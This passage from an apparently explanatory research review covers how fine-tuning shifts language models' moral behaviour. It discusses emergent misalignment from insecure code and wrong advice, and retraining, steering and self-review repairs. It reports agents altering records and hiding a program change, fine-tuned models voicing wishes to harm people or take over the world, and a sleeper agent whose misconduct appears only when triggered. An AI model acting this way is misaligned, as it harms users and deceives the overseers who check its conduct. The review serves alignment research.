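The most serious of these limits is the scope of the tests. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail evaluation. Haiku 4.5's score shows little about generalisation, because the model was trained on near copies of the test. The scores from Opus 4.5 onwards are better evidence, but only about this kind of dilemma. In a later study of other simulated workplaces, Anthropic describes AI agents that altered records, hid a change to a program and mislabelled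 a transcript.

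## What later task training does to moral behaviour

Developers often fine-tune a finished model for a particular job, such as detecting hate speech or writing code. This can accidentally change the model's moral behaviour, just as moral training can change its arithmetic. Anthropic found that Claude's good conduct lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that test rewarded harmless behaviour, while training for a particular job usually rewards only how well the model does that job.

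### Agreement with written norms

Kiehne, Ljapunov and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Effects of Learning Downstream Tasks on Moral Bias*, measured how far language models agreed with everyday norms before and after learning a new task. They took about 12,000 norms from Moral Stories, which also supplied some of Delphi's training data, and put each into nine wordings, such as "It is ___ to neglect children" and "If I were neglecting children that would be ___".

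A model counted as agreeing with this norm if, in the blank, it gave negative words such as "bad" and "wrong" a higher total probability than positive ones. Kiehne and colleagues also compared every pair of wordings and counted how often their verdicts contradicted each other.

They tested 15 models with up to seven billion weights and trained each one separately on four tasks. The first was to classify actions from Moral Stories as moral or immoral. The second was the same task with inverted norms, such as "You should park illegally". The third was to detect hateful tweets, and the fourth was little-SWAG, a commonsense test with no obvious moral slant. The table gives averages over all the models, in per cent.

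| Training | Agreement with the original norms | Contradictions, average pair of wordings | Contradictions, worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5 | 20.6 | 39.7 |
| Moral Stories | 82.7 | 16.8 | 29.5 |
| Inverted norms | 63.8 | 27.2 | 49.3 |
| Hateful tweets | 73.9 | 21.8 | 39.6 |
| little-SWAG | 66.5 | 25.2 | 46.1 |

The commonsense task, little-SWAG, lowered agreement by 11 points, almost as much as training on the opposite norms. The amount of training may explain the large drop, since little-SWAG had 74,000 training examples and the hateful tweets only 9,000. The models also learned little about hate speech, averaging about 51% on that test, so the small change in agreement after training on the tweets is hard to interpret.

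Individual models varied widely around these averages. Training on inverted norms cut GPT-2's agreement with the original norms from 79% to 35%, but raised RoBERTa-base's from 84% to 89%. ALBERT scored 92.6% on the inverted task and still agreed with the original norms 80% of the time. A model can therefore learn to apply a norm in a task without adopting it elsewhere. Kiehne and colleagues suspect that the inverted norms were so similar in form to the test prompts that some models became more consistent across wordings but kept their old verdicts.

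Other models became much less consistent. After training on the inverted norms, GPT-Neo (2.7 billion weights) gave opposite verdicts to "Stealing from others is ___" and "If I were stealing from others that would be ___", as it did for 76.7% of all norms in those two wordings. Verdicts chosen by coin toss would disagree only half the time, so the change of wording was systematically reversing the verdict. This was GPT-Neo's worst pair of wordings, but its average disagreement over all pairs also rose, from 20% to 44%. A developer could therefore conclude that the norms had survived or that they had reversed, depending on which wording they tested.

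### Insecure code and wider misconduct

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that the training data never mention. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about it. The model then gave malicious answers to some unrelated questions, saying, for example, that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. Copies trained on secure code did not give such answers. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

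The often-quoted 20% rate comes from eight questions that the researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that it was stronger after training on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when they asked it for quick ways to make money.

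To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into separate features. One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and it became more active in every misaligned model. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. Fine-tuning on insecure code would then favour a malicious character, because imitating one makes such code more likely and so lowers the training loss, and the model would also take on that character's other habits.

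Many models resist the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models twice on secure code and twice on insecure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned in both insecure-code runs. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment also fell in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models.

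The damage also tends to come late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40, before its conduct became significantly worse than the secure-code copy's. Stopping each of the seven affected runs before the decline became significant would have kept 93% of the task performance on average, but only 75% in one run. These stopping points may be slightly too late, because a real decline can start before it is statistically significant.

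Schreiber and Goldstein measure only how much more harm comes from fine-tuning on insecure code than on secure code. This isolates the effect of the bad data, but it leaves out any decline that both kinds of training cause. They cite research in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51%. A company adapting a model to its own work would need to know the total decline.

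### How many wrong answers a model tolerates

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, and varied the share of correct answers from 10% to 90%. A language model graded each trained model's answers to about 100 questions in its field and rated answers to questions outside the field for harmful or "evil" content. The table gives results for training sets whose wrong answers were obviously wrong. The first four columns of results give the number of answers graded poor or dangerous, and the last two give the percentage of harmful answers outside the field.

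| Correct training data | Bad answers, code | Bad answers, finance | Bad answers, health | Bad answers, law | Harmful elsewhere, finance model | Harmful elsewhere, law model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 | 22.5 | 29.7 |
| 25% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 | 9.5 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The code models gave no harmful answers outside their field at any level. The paper's table of moral results for health repeats the finance figures, so the effect of the health data is unknown.

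Moral behaviour needed a smaller share of correct data to recover than job performance did. With 25% correct data, the law model still gave 41 bad legal answers, but only 2.3% of its other answers were harmful. Subtle errors did more harm when they made up more of the data. The law model's rate of harmful answers was 46.5% when 90% of the training answers were subtly wrong, and zero when 75% were.

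According to the abstract, even 10% to 25% wrong data dramatically lowers performance in the field. The results don't support this if performance means avoiding bad answers, since no model trained with that much wrong data gave more than five bad answers. The number of excellent answers did fall sharply. The original GPT-4o gave 89 excellent finance answers, and the version trained on 90% correct data gave 16. But the researchers didn't fine-tune a model on entirely correct data, so fine-tuning itself may have caused this drop.

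Keeping half of the training data correct does not reliably prevent misconduct either. Ouyang and colleagues' code models may have looked harmless because the study collected only the most probable answer to each question, which can miss misconduct that appears in a small share of sampled answers. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature linked to malicious characters became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, although tests of conduct still showed no change.

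### Malicious character and wrong advice

Wrong advice can teach a model false facts, bad intentions or both. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects. They fine-tuned instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B separately on two kinds of answer to questions about health, careers and car maintenance, then tested the results on MMLU. The first kind was the wrong advice that Wang and colleagues had used. GPT-5 wrote the second kind, answering as an openly evil assistant.

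Training on the evil answers made both models much more malicious but barely changed their MMLU scores. Training on the wrong advice lowered MMLU scores across subject areas but caused almost no malicious behaviour. These results suggest that the misconduct was not a by-product of lost knowledge.

An example from the training data suggests why knowledge survived. A user asks about ankle pain after cold showers. The evil assistant correctly names poor circulation and nerve trouble as possible causes, then delights in the pain and recommends ignoring it. A model needs to know what causes ankle pain to write such an answer, whereas the wrong-advice data train it to make false statements.

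This separation doesn't hold for every model. Wang and colleagues had found that the same kind of wrong advice made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. GPT-4o is probably much larger than the two open models, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. MMLU also wouldn't detect a decline in writing or tool use, because it is a multiple-choice test. Still, the evil models' benchmark scores stayed stable while their conduct got much worse, as happened with the GPT-4.1 models that adopted extreme views.

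### Training a model back

Wang and colleagues needed very little data to repair a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1% after 35 updates of four secure-code examples each, and to 0.5% after the same number of updates on correct health advice. On a wider set of tests, however, some kinds of misconduct had not returned to their original level after 180 updates. Although health advice reduced the wider misconduct, the model repaired with it remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code.

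Other attempts were less successful. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 insecure programs, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. They tested the models with 320 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The table gives harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1.

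| Model | Trained on | After bad data | After correct data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three sizes | Trivia | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Average of three sizes | Code | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Full GPT-4.1 | Trivia | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Code | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Before any of this training, the average was 0.07, so the repair undid slightly less than half of the damage. It worked best on the full model trained on trivia and failed on the smallest model trained on code.

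These scores are high partly because Vaugrante and colleagues generated ten replies to each prompt and counted only the most harmful. If a model gave a harmful reply one time in ten, about 65% of its sets of ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰) would contain at least one. They tested the original models the same way, so the comparison with them is fair.

The models' stated intentions improved more than their behaviour. When asked to choose between harmful and harmless courses of action, the misaligned trivia models scored 0.92 for harmful intentions. Retraining cut that score to 0.09, but their replies still scored 0.43 for harmfulness. A developer who relied on the stated intentions would have thought the repair nearly complete. The experiment did not test general ability, so it is unclear how the two rounds of training affected other skills.

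A repair can also look more lasting than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model and protect it from the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched their lengths, the protection disappeared and the model became misaligned again. Longer answers contain more tokens to train on, which may be why the first repair seemed so strong.

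Developers can also try to correct a model's activations without retraining it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3.3-70B that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial data, while the original model gave none. Steering its activations towards honesty raised its score on an honesty test from 46% to 79% with one method and 75% with another, above the original model's 56%. However, it still gave misaligned answers 24.2% of the time with the first method and 20.8% with the second.

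### An ethical review during training

Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, tried to prevent the damage by having a model review its own conduct while it learned a task. Qwen3-4B trained on the insecure-code task and also answered ordinary questions. A frozen copy of the model judged whether the answers were ethical, using a question based on Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Each answer that failed the review was paired with an ethical alternative, and these pairs supplied the data for DPO:

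total loss = task loss + 0.1 × DPO loss

The model and its frozen copy are identical at the start, so the DPO loss on any pair is −log σ(0), or 0.69, and adds only 0.07 to the total loss after weighting. This small weight lets the task dominate training while the pairs steadily push the model away from the rejected answers.

A larger Qwen model then scored the trained model's answers to 24 harmless questions for alignment. Over five runs, the average was 91 out of 100 with the review and 85 without it. The review barely changed accuracy on the insecure-code task and made training only about 3% slower. The method also restored the alignment score when applied afterwards, from every stage of misalignment that Kolář tested. Changing the review question, even to "what would Jesus do?", made little difference.

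The benefit is less certain than the name suggests. The larger model often gave 85 or 90 to harmless answers that didn't match its preferences, so a gap of six points could partly reflect those preferences. Steering the model's activations scored 90, within the margin of error. The stable task accuracy also means that the model still learned to write insecure code, which could harm people who run it, even though the review protected the model's answers to other questions.

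The method depended on the rejected answers. When Kolář trained only on good answers, the model did not recover, although Wang and colleagues had repaired GPT-4o that way. The difference may come from the models or the data, but neither study tested the other's set-up.

The review also failed on a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave well until a trigger appears in its prompt. Without the trigger, the model's answers passed the review, so training had nothing to correct. Once Kolář activated the bad behaviour, the review detected it and training removed it. Repaired models may also need checks with possible triggers present, since *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can leave misconduct that appears only in certain contexts. GPT-4o models trained partly on insecure code gave more misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming when the prompt included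 a code template.
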